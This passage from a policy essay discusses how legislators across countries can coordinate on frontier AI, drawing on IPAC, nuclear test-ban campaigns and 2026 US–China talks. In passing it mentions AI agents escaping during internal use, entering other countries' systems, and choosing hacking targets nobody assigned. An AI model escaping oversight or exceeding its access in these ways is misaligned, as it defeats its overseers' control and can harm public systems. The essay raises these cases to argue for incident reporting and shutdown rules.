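The members did get information that a single national committee might have used less well. Shortly before the London meeting, Collins obtained internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed. British parliamentary privilege let his committee publish them, and legislators everywhere could then quote them.

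### The China alliance and Huawei

The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC) started on 4 June 2020 with legislators from eight countries and the European Parliament. Its founders included the British Conservative Iain Duncan Smith, the Labour peer Helena Kennedy, and the American senators Marco Rubio (Republican) and Robert Menendez (Democrat). Members wanted democracies to take a firmer, common line towards China. They chose co-chairs from different parties in each legislature, which made the alliance harder to dismiss as one party's project.

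Six weeks later, Britain reversed its policy on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. The dates help to separate the possible causes:

- On 28 January, the government allowed Huawei a limited part in Britain's 5G networks, capped at 35 percent of the less sensitive equipment.
- On 10 March, 38 Conservatives supported an amendment by Duncan Smith to remove Huawei by the end of 2022. They lost by 306 votes to 282.
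- On 15 May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology.
- On 4 June, IPAC began work.
- On 14 July, ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered its removal by the end of 2027.

The American sanctions were the immediate reason. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told the Commons that the sanctions had made Huawei's supply chain so uncertain that Britain could no longer be confident that the company's future equipment would be secure. The government's cybersecurity experts supported him in a review. The rebels had made arguments about security and dependence on China in March, but the government had kept its policy.

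But the rebellion probably affected how ministers responded to the sanctions. The government had a majority of about 80, so roughly 40 Conservative rebels could defeat it if the opposition parties voted with them. It planned to introduce a telecoms security bill, which would give the rebels another chance to do so. Ministers who might have looked for a partial solution therefore had good reason to choose a full ban. Even so, they gave the industry until 2027, five years longer than Duncan Smith had wanted.

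IPAC deserves almost none of this credit, because the rebels organised in Westminster before the alliance existed, and six weeks was too short for it to change British policy much. Its members may have helped by showing that legislators elsewhere shared the rebels' concerns. A legislator who wants to copy the result should first find 40 colleagues willing to vote against their own government.

IPAC's later work is a better test of what an alliance can do. At a meeting in Taipei in July 2024, members agreed on a model resolution rejecting China's claim that a 1971 UN vote had settled Taiwan's status. By the end of November, the Australian Senate, the Dutch lower house, the European Parliament and the Canadian and British Houses of Commons had all passed motions on the subject. The motions changed no laws, but they showed that an alliance can turn one text into votes in five legislatures within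 four months, faster than any standing body described here has done.

Members of the alliance have faced retaliation for its focus on China. Beijing imposed sanctions on several of them in 2021, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged Chinese hackers who they said had targeted IPAC members' email accounts. Legislators who form an AI alliance should expect governments, and perhaps companies, to target them too. They would also be wise to keep the new alliance separate from IPAC, even if the two share members, because Chinese officials would treat any proposal from IPAC as hostile.

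### Nuclear testing and the rule of one third

An older network, Parliamentarians for World Order (later Parliamentarians for Global Action), worked in the early 1980s for a halt to the nuclear arms race. Its organisers, who included the Icelandic legislator and future president Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson, could not make the United States and the Soviet Union negotiate, so they used the network's contacts to reach heads of other governments who might press both.

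On 22 May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania jointly appealed for an end to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, in what became known as the Six-Nation Initiative. The network can claim much of the credit for the appeal itself, since its members had proposed the idea and carried it between capitals. An Indian trust gave the network the first Indira Gandhi Prize in 1986, which suggests that people close to the Indian government also gave it credit.

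It is much harder to show that the appeal changed nuclear policy. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985. The following March, in a reply to the six leaders, he promised not to resume testing after that halt expired as long as the United States did not test. The initiative gave him an occasion to make this promise and an audience for it, but he had his own economic and diplomatic reasons to slow the arms race. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

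The network then used a rule in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The rule let one third of the treaty's parties force a conference on an amendment. In August 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed an amendment to ban all tests. By the next spring about 40 of the nearly 120 parties had asked for a conference, many of them after their own legislators had pressed for it, so the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had to convene one.

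The conference met in New York in January 1991. It could not adopt the amendment because adoption required a majority of the parties, including all three nuclear powers that had first signed the treaty, and the United States and Britain were opposed. Delegates voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions and only the United States and Britain against, to let the conference's president continue consultations.

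Governments opened a complete test ban for signature within six years, but they negotiated it separately in Geneva. The Soviet and American testing halts of the early 1990s did more to produce the ban than the conference did. The conference's main effect was probably to make two governments defend their position in public and to sustain demand for a ban until conditions improved. It also showed legislators that 40 governments could use procedure to force a discussion but not a result.

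It would be worth looking for a similar opening in AI. Legislators could search the treaties and the rules of international bodies their countries already belong to for any provision that lets a minority of members call a meeting, demand a report or propose an amendment. This search would take little effort and require no votes from countries with leading AI laboratories.

### A working procedure

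These cases suggest that legislators working together on frontier AI could start with a shared text, as IPAC did. Sobel's bill in Britain and the Sanders–Casar bill in the United States would both ban superintelligence, but Sobel's defines it by its ability to defeat a state's security forces, and the American bill mostly by its superiority to humans. The same system could therefore be illegal in one country and legal in the other. To avoid this, sponsors could agree on one definition and one main duty, and leave penalties and regulators to each country's drafters.

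Incident reporting would be a good subject for a first shared text because it already has broad support. To prevent another delay like the one after the Medicare breach, a clause could give developers 48 hours, the deadline House Democrats have already requested, to notify a named office in every country whose systems their AI had entered. A company would then have the same duty everywhere and could not easily object that the laws conflicted.

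The sponsors would then introduce their bills in the same week. Reporters would have one story instead of several minor ones, and any sponsor accused of acting alone could point to the others. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, has argued that democracies should coordinate domestic reforms on AI. In September 2026, Sobel and Sanders introduced their bills 15 days apart. If they had agreed on wording and a date, they could have presented the bills as two parts of one proposal.

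A simple calculation shows what to expect from such bills. Suppose legislators introduce them in five countries, and each has a 10 percent chance of becoming law, roughly the odds for a private member's bill at Westminster in a good session. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

If each of the five bills has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that all five pass is one in 100,000. A limit that takes effect only when every country has matched it would almost never take effect. Even if it required only three of the five, the chance would be under 1 percent. The real odds are better because success in one country would help the others, but the sponsors should still design each bill to do some good by itself. An incident-reporting law could start at once. A more burdensome limit could wait for a named country, such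 as the United States, rather than for every country.

The choice of host matters most in a joint hearing, because foreign members attend as guests and only the host committee can compel a witness. The hearing should therefore be held where the witness lives or where the company has most to lose, which for the American laboratories usually means Washington. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas there from January, and they could let foreign colleagues submit questions or sit with them. The group should also call witnesses who think restraint is a mistake, because a one-sided hearing would be less useful to members who have to persuade undecided colleagues at home.

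If Congress refuses, committees in several countries can hold separate hearings in the same week, ask each company's local executives the same questions, and compare the answers. If a company told Canadian MPs that it had no record of escaped agents but told Australian senators that it had recorded two, it would have to explain the difference.

Exchanging evidence needs the most care. A document is safe to use anywhere once a committee has published it, but privilege in one country does not protect the person who supplied it from being sued or prosecuted in another. The software executive who gave Collins the Facebook papers had to answer for it to the Californian court. Staff should therefore exchange published material by default, and take legal advice before they ask a witness for anything confidential. They could also keep a shared table of what each company has told each parliament about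 incidents, tests and safeguards. A small parliament with no AI specialists could use this table to question a company with almost no extra time or money.

Legislators can use both kinds of organisation. A group from perhaps six or eight countries could write the text and test it in their legislatures, then ask the IPU's assembly to vote on the parts that worked. The group's European members could raise the same text in the Council of Europe's assembly, whose recommendations governments have to answer. The group would need American members from both parties, because a bill that cannot bind the American laboratories would do little to restrain frontier AI. It would also need a separate way to learn what Chinese legislators and officials might accept. The IPU, though cautious, is better placed to provide this than any alliance of democracies.

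## Dealing with a rival government

Any lasting limit on frontier AI will probably need an understanding between the United States and China. Legislators cannot conclude one themselves, but they can visit the other country to gather facts, tell its officials what colleagues at home would accept, and use what they learn to press their own executive. Careless contact, however, can damage talks that diplomats have spent months preparing.

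### What legislators may do abroad

In 1798 George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, sailed to France on his own initiative to try to end its undeclared naval war with the United States. Congress responded with the Logan Act of 1799, which is still in force. It forbids American citizens acting "without authority of the United States" to communicate with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The penalty is up to three years in prison.

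Prosecutors have almost never used the Logan Act. Grand juries indicted a Kentucky farmer in 1803 and a merchant in 1852, but neither was convicted. Senators John Sparkman and George McGovern visited Cuba, and in 1975 the State Department said that nothing in the Act appeared to stop members of Congress from talking with foreign officials as part of their legislative duties. It added that the executive had known the purpose of the trip and had validated the senators' passports. A member is therefore safest informing the State Department before leaving.

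The courts have put a firmer limit on negotiating. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court wrote that the president alone negotiates and that "into the field of negotiation the Senate cannot intrude". The case was about an arms embargo that Congress itself had authorised, so the Court did not need that statement to decide it. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court confirmed that only the president can recognise foreign governments, but declined to give him sole control of all foreign policy. Congress can decide by law which chips American companies may sell to China, but its members have no authority to offer those chips to Chinese officials in return for limits on training.

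Britain has no equivalent of the Logan Act. British members of Parliament face a political limit instead, because foreign officials know that a member outside the government cannot deliver anything that ministers oppose.

A visiting legislator should give information and avoid making offers. A senator can tell a Chinese official that the Senate would probably reject a limit that lacked inspections. If he adds that he could get chip controls relaxed in return for inspections, the official may take that offer into the formal talks and ask the American negotiators why theirs is worse. Members should ask their diplomats beforehand what is under discussion, since a harmless-sounding remark can reveal a fallback position. They should also let the embassy send someone to take notes, in case the hosts later publish a different account of the meeting.

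### Senators at the Geneva talks

By 1985, American presidents had signed three arms treaties with the Soviet Union that the Senate had never approved. Two of the treaties limited nuclear explosions, and the third, SALT II, capped long-range weapons. Shortly before new talks opened in Geneva, the Senate's leaders, Republican Bob Dole and Democrat Robert Byrd, set up an Arms Control Observer Group with members from both parties.

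The observers travelled to Geneva, where the American negotiators briefed them in confidence and they met informally with members of the Soviet delegation. They did not take part in the negotiations or propose terms. American negotiators learned early which clauses might lose them votes, and Soviet officials could hear directly from people who would vote on the result.

In May 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 for the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Senators had delayed the vote that month until the Soviet government settled disputes about inspections. The senators who observed the negotiations deserve only part of the credit, because the treaty was popular and made the Soviet Union destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. But unlike Byrd's Kyoto resolution, the observer group let senators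 raise objections while negotiators could still act on them.

The Senate could create a similar group for AI talks with China, if the administration agreed to brief it. Its leaders should include senators who doubt that any deal is possible. A doubter who attends the briefings and decides that the terms are sound can persuade colleagues who wouldn't listen to Sanders.

### Three congressmen at a Soviet radar

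In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it a violation, but Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

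In September 1987 the Soviets let three House Democrats, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the Krasnoyarsk radar site with technical specialists and a reporter. The visitors spent several hours there and took many photographs. They found the building unfinished and poorly made, with no protection against a nuclear blast. This was useful evidence because the Americans' worst fear was that the radar would guide interceptors during a war, and it would have needed such protection to do that.

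The visiting legislators could not determine the radar's purpose because it was not working yet. They also went beyond their evidence when they said that an unfinished radar did not yet violate the treaty, a legal judgement that nothing they saw on the site could prove. The administration replied that the radar's location and direction violated the treaty, and satellites had already established both.

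The administration was right that the radar broke the treaty. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to his own parliament, and the Soviet Union later dismantled the radar. The visit may still have helped. It gave both governments a precedent for opening a secret site, and within weeks Gorbachev announced a pause in construction. He wanted better relations anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the visit caused the pause.

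A delegation to a Chinese data centre could inspect the power supply, ask engineers how they would shut a system down, and find out whether anyone had rehearsed a shutdown. Its members could not tell by looking at the chips which model was being trained. They should take specialists, decide before the trip which questions a visit can answer, and report what they saw separately from any conclusion about compliance.

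### The letter to Iran

On 9 March 2015, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton published an open letter to Iran's leaders. The Obama administration and five other governments were then negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The senators warned that, without Congress's approval, a deal would be only an executive agreement that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen".

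This was largely correct as a description of American law. But it did not tie Obama's hands in the way Schelling thought useful to a negotiator, because the 47 senators did not tell Iran which terms would satisfy them. They made every American promise worth less, so Iran had reason to offer less in return or to demand its benefits sooner.

The talks continued, and the governments reached a deal that July. Thousands of Americans petitioned for prosecutions under the Logan Act, but nobody was charged. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal, as the letter's signers had warned Iran that a later president could. The signers can therefore defend their warning as true, but they could have given it to Obama and used it to argue for a settlement that Congress would support.

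Congress found a better method within two months. The Senate voted 98 to 1, with Cotton opposed, for a law that made the president submit any deal for review and delayed relief from American sanctions while members considered it. Critics of the deal could vote for the law because it gave them a chance to stop the agreement, and supporters could because it let the talks continue. An AI version could require the president to send Congress the full text of any agreement with China, with an assessment of how the United States would detect cheating.

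### What members of Congress wanted from the September summit

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. According to Semafor, Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Xi was due in Washington on 24 September, which gave members of Congress a date to work towards.

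Sanders made the largest demand. On 12 September he called for a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Zee News (2026). A letter of 18 September from 29 House Democrats was much more modest. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists its four requests to Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio:

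- shared safety standards and red lines
- a permanent channel for emergencies and for reporting anomalies
- action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- discussions between American and Chinese researchers about safety

Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari, who also want to ban superintelligence, signed this letter requesting talks. Supporters of a ban can sign such a request without giving up their larger demand, and it may bring in colleagues who would never support a ban.

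Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump on 23 September. They wanted a formal agreement with China on common testing rules and asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They also asked for "technological verification" of whatever the two governments agree, according to the text quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. No Republican signed, and seventeen senators are a quarter of the number needed to approve a treaty and half the number needed to block one.

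The letter also came late. Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September and proposed an "alert mechanism" for AI incidents, according to the Greek site enikos.gr. The senators wrote three days later, so their letter cannot have prompted the proposal. The House letter came two days before the meeting and might have had some influence, but the administration had been preparing the talks since May.

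### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, who won his seat as a Republican, proposed a law, which would be more durable. Their bill, described in IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, would remove legal barriers that keep American safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese ones. Experts need this protection because American export rules can treat some technical conversations with a foreigner as exports. They still could not share trade secrets, sensitive security information or anything that would help with distillation (using one model's outputs to train another).

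The bill would require the administration to seek a hotline and binding safeguards covering testing, independent audits, incident reporting and verification. The talks would focus on loss of human control, major cyberattacks, and AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill would also authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, to develop common tests with outside experts. The State and Commerce departments would report to Congress every month.

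These provisions differ in how well they could bind an unwilling president. He could argue that an order to negotiate intrudes on his constitutional power, or obey it by holding one token meeting. Congress is on stronger ground when it changes what experts may lawfully discuss, funds a testing centre and demands reports. The $100 million would still need a separate spending law, because an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money. If sponsors must shorten the bill to pass it, they should keep the legal protection and the monthly reports. The protection would let specialists start work before political leaders are ready, and members would soon learn from the reports if nothing was happening.

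### The pressure for tighter chip controls

Other Democrats worried that Trump would give too much away. In October 2025, before an earlier meeting with Xi, Senate Democrats led by Chuck Schumer and Catherine Cortez Masto wrote that AI chips should never be up for negotiation. On the eve of the September summit, Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press him on his dealings with China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

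Talks and chip controls are compatible up to a point. Maria Cantwell, who signed Van Hollen's letter, supports both. In October she proposed a hotline with Beijing, modelled on the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow, and closer coordination of export controls with allies, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. A hotline requires no concession on chips, but a cap on training might, since China would want something in return for accepting a limit while it is behind, and access to American chips is an obvious thing to ask for.

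A senator who refuses in advance to negotiate over chip export controls makes a cap on frontier AI harder to negotiate. But if the United States relaxed the controls first, it would lose its best way to make China want an agreement, and Chinese companies could use the chips to catch up. Schumer's colleagues might be more willing to accept a law that eased the controls only in return for verified limits than a promise that the president would use his judgement.

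Republicans were also divided over engagement. Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, praised Trump and Xi for working together but insisted that the United States keep its lead in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. He has not endorsed limits on frontier AI, but a senator who supports both cooperation and a US lead would be a sensible early recruit for an observer group.

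### What Trump and Xi agreed

The September summit produced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the American statement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

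The two governments used different names. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* reported that China's statement used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Diplomats can work with two names, but any shared text that limited "super intelligence" would have to define it.

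In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That is close to one of the House Democrats' requests, although sharing practices would not require either country to test anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he did not mention the armed forces (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). In November 2024, by contrast,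 both governments announced that Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A legislator could ask Rubio whether any written text supports Bessent's broader version, and what "involved" requires of an officer who has seconds to approve a target.

The two presidents discussed AI before the end of November, which may or may not count as the promised exchange. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had reported that another round of talks was likely around the Shenzhen summit, but neither Global Times nor Rediff mentions a separate meeting of specialists. A committee could settle whether the exchange took place by asking the Treasury for the date, the participant list and the next agenda.

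| What members asked for | Result by late November |
|---|---|
| Crisis channel | Agreed in principle; no public rules for its use |
| Shared standards | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices |
| Red lines | Human involvement in military decisions, on Bessent's account |
| Verification | Nothing announced |
| Mutual slowdown or pause | Nothing announced |

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump repeated that he opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A new American rule took effect the same day, requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres there, and it exempts companies based in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China's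 commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could collapse too, because Bessent and He handle both trade and AI.

Legislators can help most with the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Without a reporting requirement, what American officials can share will depend on what OpenAI or Anthropic chooses to disclose. Legislators can pass an incident-reporting law without an agreement with China, and it would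 give American officials information to share through the channel.

### Whom to talk to in China

China's constitution makes the National People's Congress the highest organ of state power, but the Communist Party controls the Congress. Its nearly 3,000 deputies meet for about a week each March. A Standing Committee of about 170 members does most of the legislating between sessions and approves important treaties.

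The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress can improve a bill or slow it down. In April 1999 a change to the highway law fell one vote short, and it passed six months later. But the committee is unlikely to block an AI agreement that the Party leadership wants, or to force one that it does not want. Chinese officials therefore cannot credibly claim that their legislature limits what they can agree to, though they can use it to explain a delay. China signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, submitted it to the Congress for approval several years later, and has still not ratified it.

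Members of the Chinese legislature are still worth meeting. The Standing Committee added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and its staff can explain what Chinese companies already have to do. Meetings may need preparation, because the United States sanctioned 14 of the committee's vice-chairs in 2020 over Hong Kong, and China has sanctioned several members of Congress.

Officials and scientists will usually be more informative. He Lifeng conducts the talks with Bessent, though a visiting backbencher is unlikely to get more than a courtesy call. The Foreign Ministry handles arms control. The Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services, so its officials can say how they would learn that a model had escaped. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions founded in 2025, is the closest equivalent to the British and American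 testing bodies. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has signed statements on catastrophic AI risk with Western colleagues. Fu Ying, a former diplomat who once chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, has worked on AI safety at Tsinghua University.

None of these people can speak freely against government policy, and some will report the conversation. A visitor can still learn a good deal by asking each of them the same practical questions, such as which incidents China would report and who would answer the hotline at night. If their answers differ, the Chinese side has probably not decided, and American negotiators would want to know that.

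### Would China cheat, or use the talks to catch up?

Opponents of talks have good reasons for distrust. A rival may break a treaty and lie about it, as the Soviet Union did for six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, is an even worse precedent. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, and Western governments began to learn its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Like that programme, a hidden training run would be harder to detect than a radar, which a satellite can photograph.

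China also has a motive to cheat. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position could agree to a cap, watch American laboratories slow down and continue in secret. It could also use expert meetings to learn methods that its own companies lack. Even safety research can help those companies compete, since techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem.

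Supporters reply that talks do not depend on trust. "We don't talk to the Chinese because we trust them or agree with them," Liccardo said, comparing the situation with the Cold War. He argued that the two countries share a danger, because an AI agent that escapes in Shanghai could shut down a hospital in Ohio, and neither government would gain from mistaking the accident for an attack. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) add that talks would help Washington learn more about China's advances and weaknesses.

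This reply works well for a hotline, because if China stays silent or lies, the United States is roughly where it would have been without one, provided nobody relaxes other defences because the line exists. The main weakness of a hotline is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A fixed duty officer and regular test calls would make silence less likely and easier to notice.

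Expert talks carry more risk, which the Liccardo–Kiley bill tries to limit by restricting what participants may share. Participants could compare how they test for dangerous abilities and respond to an escaped agent, without discussing how anyone trains a model. The other side's developers can learn something useful even from a test, so government specialists should review the material first.

The reply does not by itself justify a cap on training, because each government could still hope that the other would limit itself alone. Each would have to make its commitment conditional on the other's compliance, and verification would have to expose a breach before it produced a decisive lead. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has argued that the United States and China should explore slowing AI together (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026)). Exploring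 a slowdown would not commit either country to one. A legislator who distrusts China could support the hotline and the expert talks now, but refuse to vote for any cap until the specialists had shown that they could detect cheating.

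## What countries without the leading laboratories can do together

Most of the world's legislators work in countries that have no part in the talks between Bessent and He. Many of these countries are middle powers, which have diplomatic or economic weight but none of the leading AI laboratories. In the autumn of 2026, two groups made up mostly of middle powers issued joint texts on frontier AI. Neither text is legally binding, but legislators can ask their leaders to act on a text they signed or explain why they didn't sign.

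### The call from Finland and Norway

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first text on 21 September, the day before Trump's speech at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
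- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders had signed by the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries. Eight are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 12 are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

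*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the declaration. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration* (2026) suggested that some absent governments may have wanted to lead their own initiative.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the proposal's text only asks UN members to explore creating an institution, and does not ask anyone to slow down. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that it sets no thresholds and does not make testing compulsory.

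The leaders addressed their request for testing to companies, but a company can only bind itself, so legislators would have to make the testing mandatory. A Canadian or Australian MP could ask the prime minister when the government will introduce a testing bill. In the EU, ministers may answer that the AI Act is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 9 October that the Act could deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Von der Leyen had signed the call for stronger oversight less than three weeks earlier, so members of the European Parliament could ask her what she thinks the Act lacks.

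Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a world agreement would be too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that negotiating one would take years, while governments could already enforce European law and laws against hacking. He expects that the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end reckless behaviour. Using existing law is faster, but hacking laws usually require intent, which would be hard to prove when an AI agent chose a target that nobody had assigned to it.

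### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 participants, in person and by video, including Altman, Amodei and Bessent. The meeting produced a second text, which the Élysée titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Governments disagree about who signed it. The Dutch list has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office lists six, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). The Dutch list matches France plus the eight countries whose leaders attended, as listed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). It may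 therefore be a record of attendance, so six is the safer count. A British MP could ask ministers in writing whether Britain signed.

Ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Subject | September call | Paris Declaration |
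|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models | Mandatory before release | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | Signatories explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when AI crosses them | Absent |
| Shutdown | Absent | Developers build in ways to shut down models under their control |
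| Test results | Absent | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a shared repository |
| Whistleblowers | Absent | Governments offer confidential channels |
| Large-scale harm | Absent | Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible, including across borders |

The declaration leaves out the call's firmest demand, but it covers a gap that testing before release would leave. In it, developers promise to be able to shut a model down "during training and internal use", the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

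The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and checks by independent evaluators. This may be the strongest promise in the declaration, but it has little effect in a country without such standards. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. A legislature can add a timetable and sanctions by writing the promises into law. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to oppose a bill requiring a tested shutdown procedure, because both have already agreed to have one.

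### Britain as an "honest broker"

When Britain did not join the September call, Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, urged Andy Burnham to sign it. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, Jones wrote that the signatories were Britain's natural allies. He suspected that ministers wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because American companies give the AI Security Institute special access to their models. He proposed that Britain sign and then offer to negotiate with the United States over how the call would apply, including a form of mandatory testing that did not harm competition.

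The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, went much further and asked for a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI and an agency modelled on the IAEA. Burnham wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" between countries. He said he wanted to assure Trump that he was looking for a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and accepting AI without more guardrails.

Burnham defends staying out by arguing that a broker should not join one side before talks begin. But little in the call would offend Washington, apart from mandatory testing and an international institution, and Canada signed it without losing its access to American officials. In February 2025, Britain also refused to sign an AI summit declaration, as did the United States, though France, China and India had accepted it. Downing Street said it could not agree to every part of the text, according to Rediff's *US, UK refuse to sign international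 AI declaration*. A country that repeatedly stays out alongside the United States may find it harder to persuade Beijing that it is neutral.

Since then the government has preferred arrangements it can shape itself. In October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The two countries will develop compatible security standards, share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and consider exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. Burnham joined the Paris meeting and offered the institute's expertise. By the end of November he was promoting his own Manchester Compact through the G20.

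One advantage of his approach over the call is that the United States and China are both in the G20. It leaves the details until 2027. British MPs who want more could ask him to include mandatory testing in the compact, or to say which government objected.

### What middle powers have to bargain with

#### Access to their markets

The EU's market is the most useful for influencing AI developers. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model there, wherever the company trained it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

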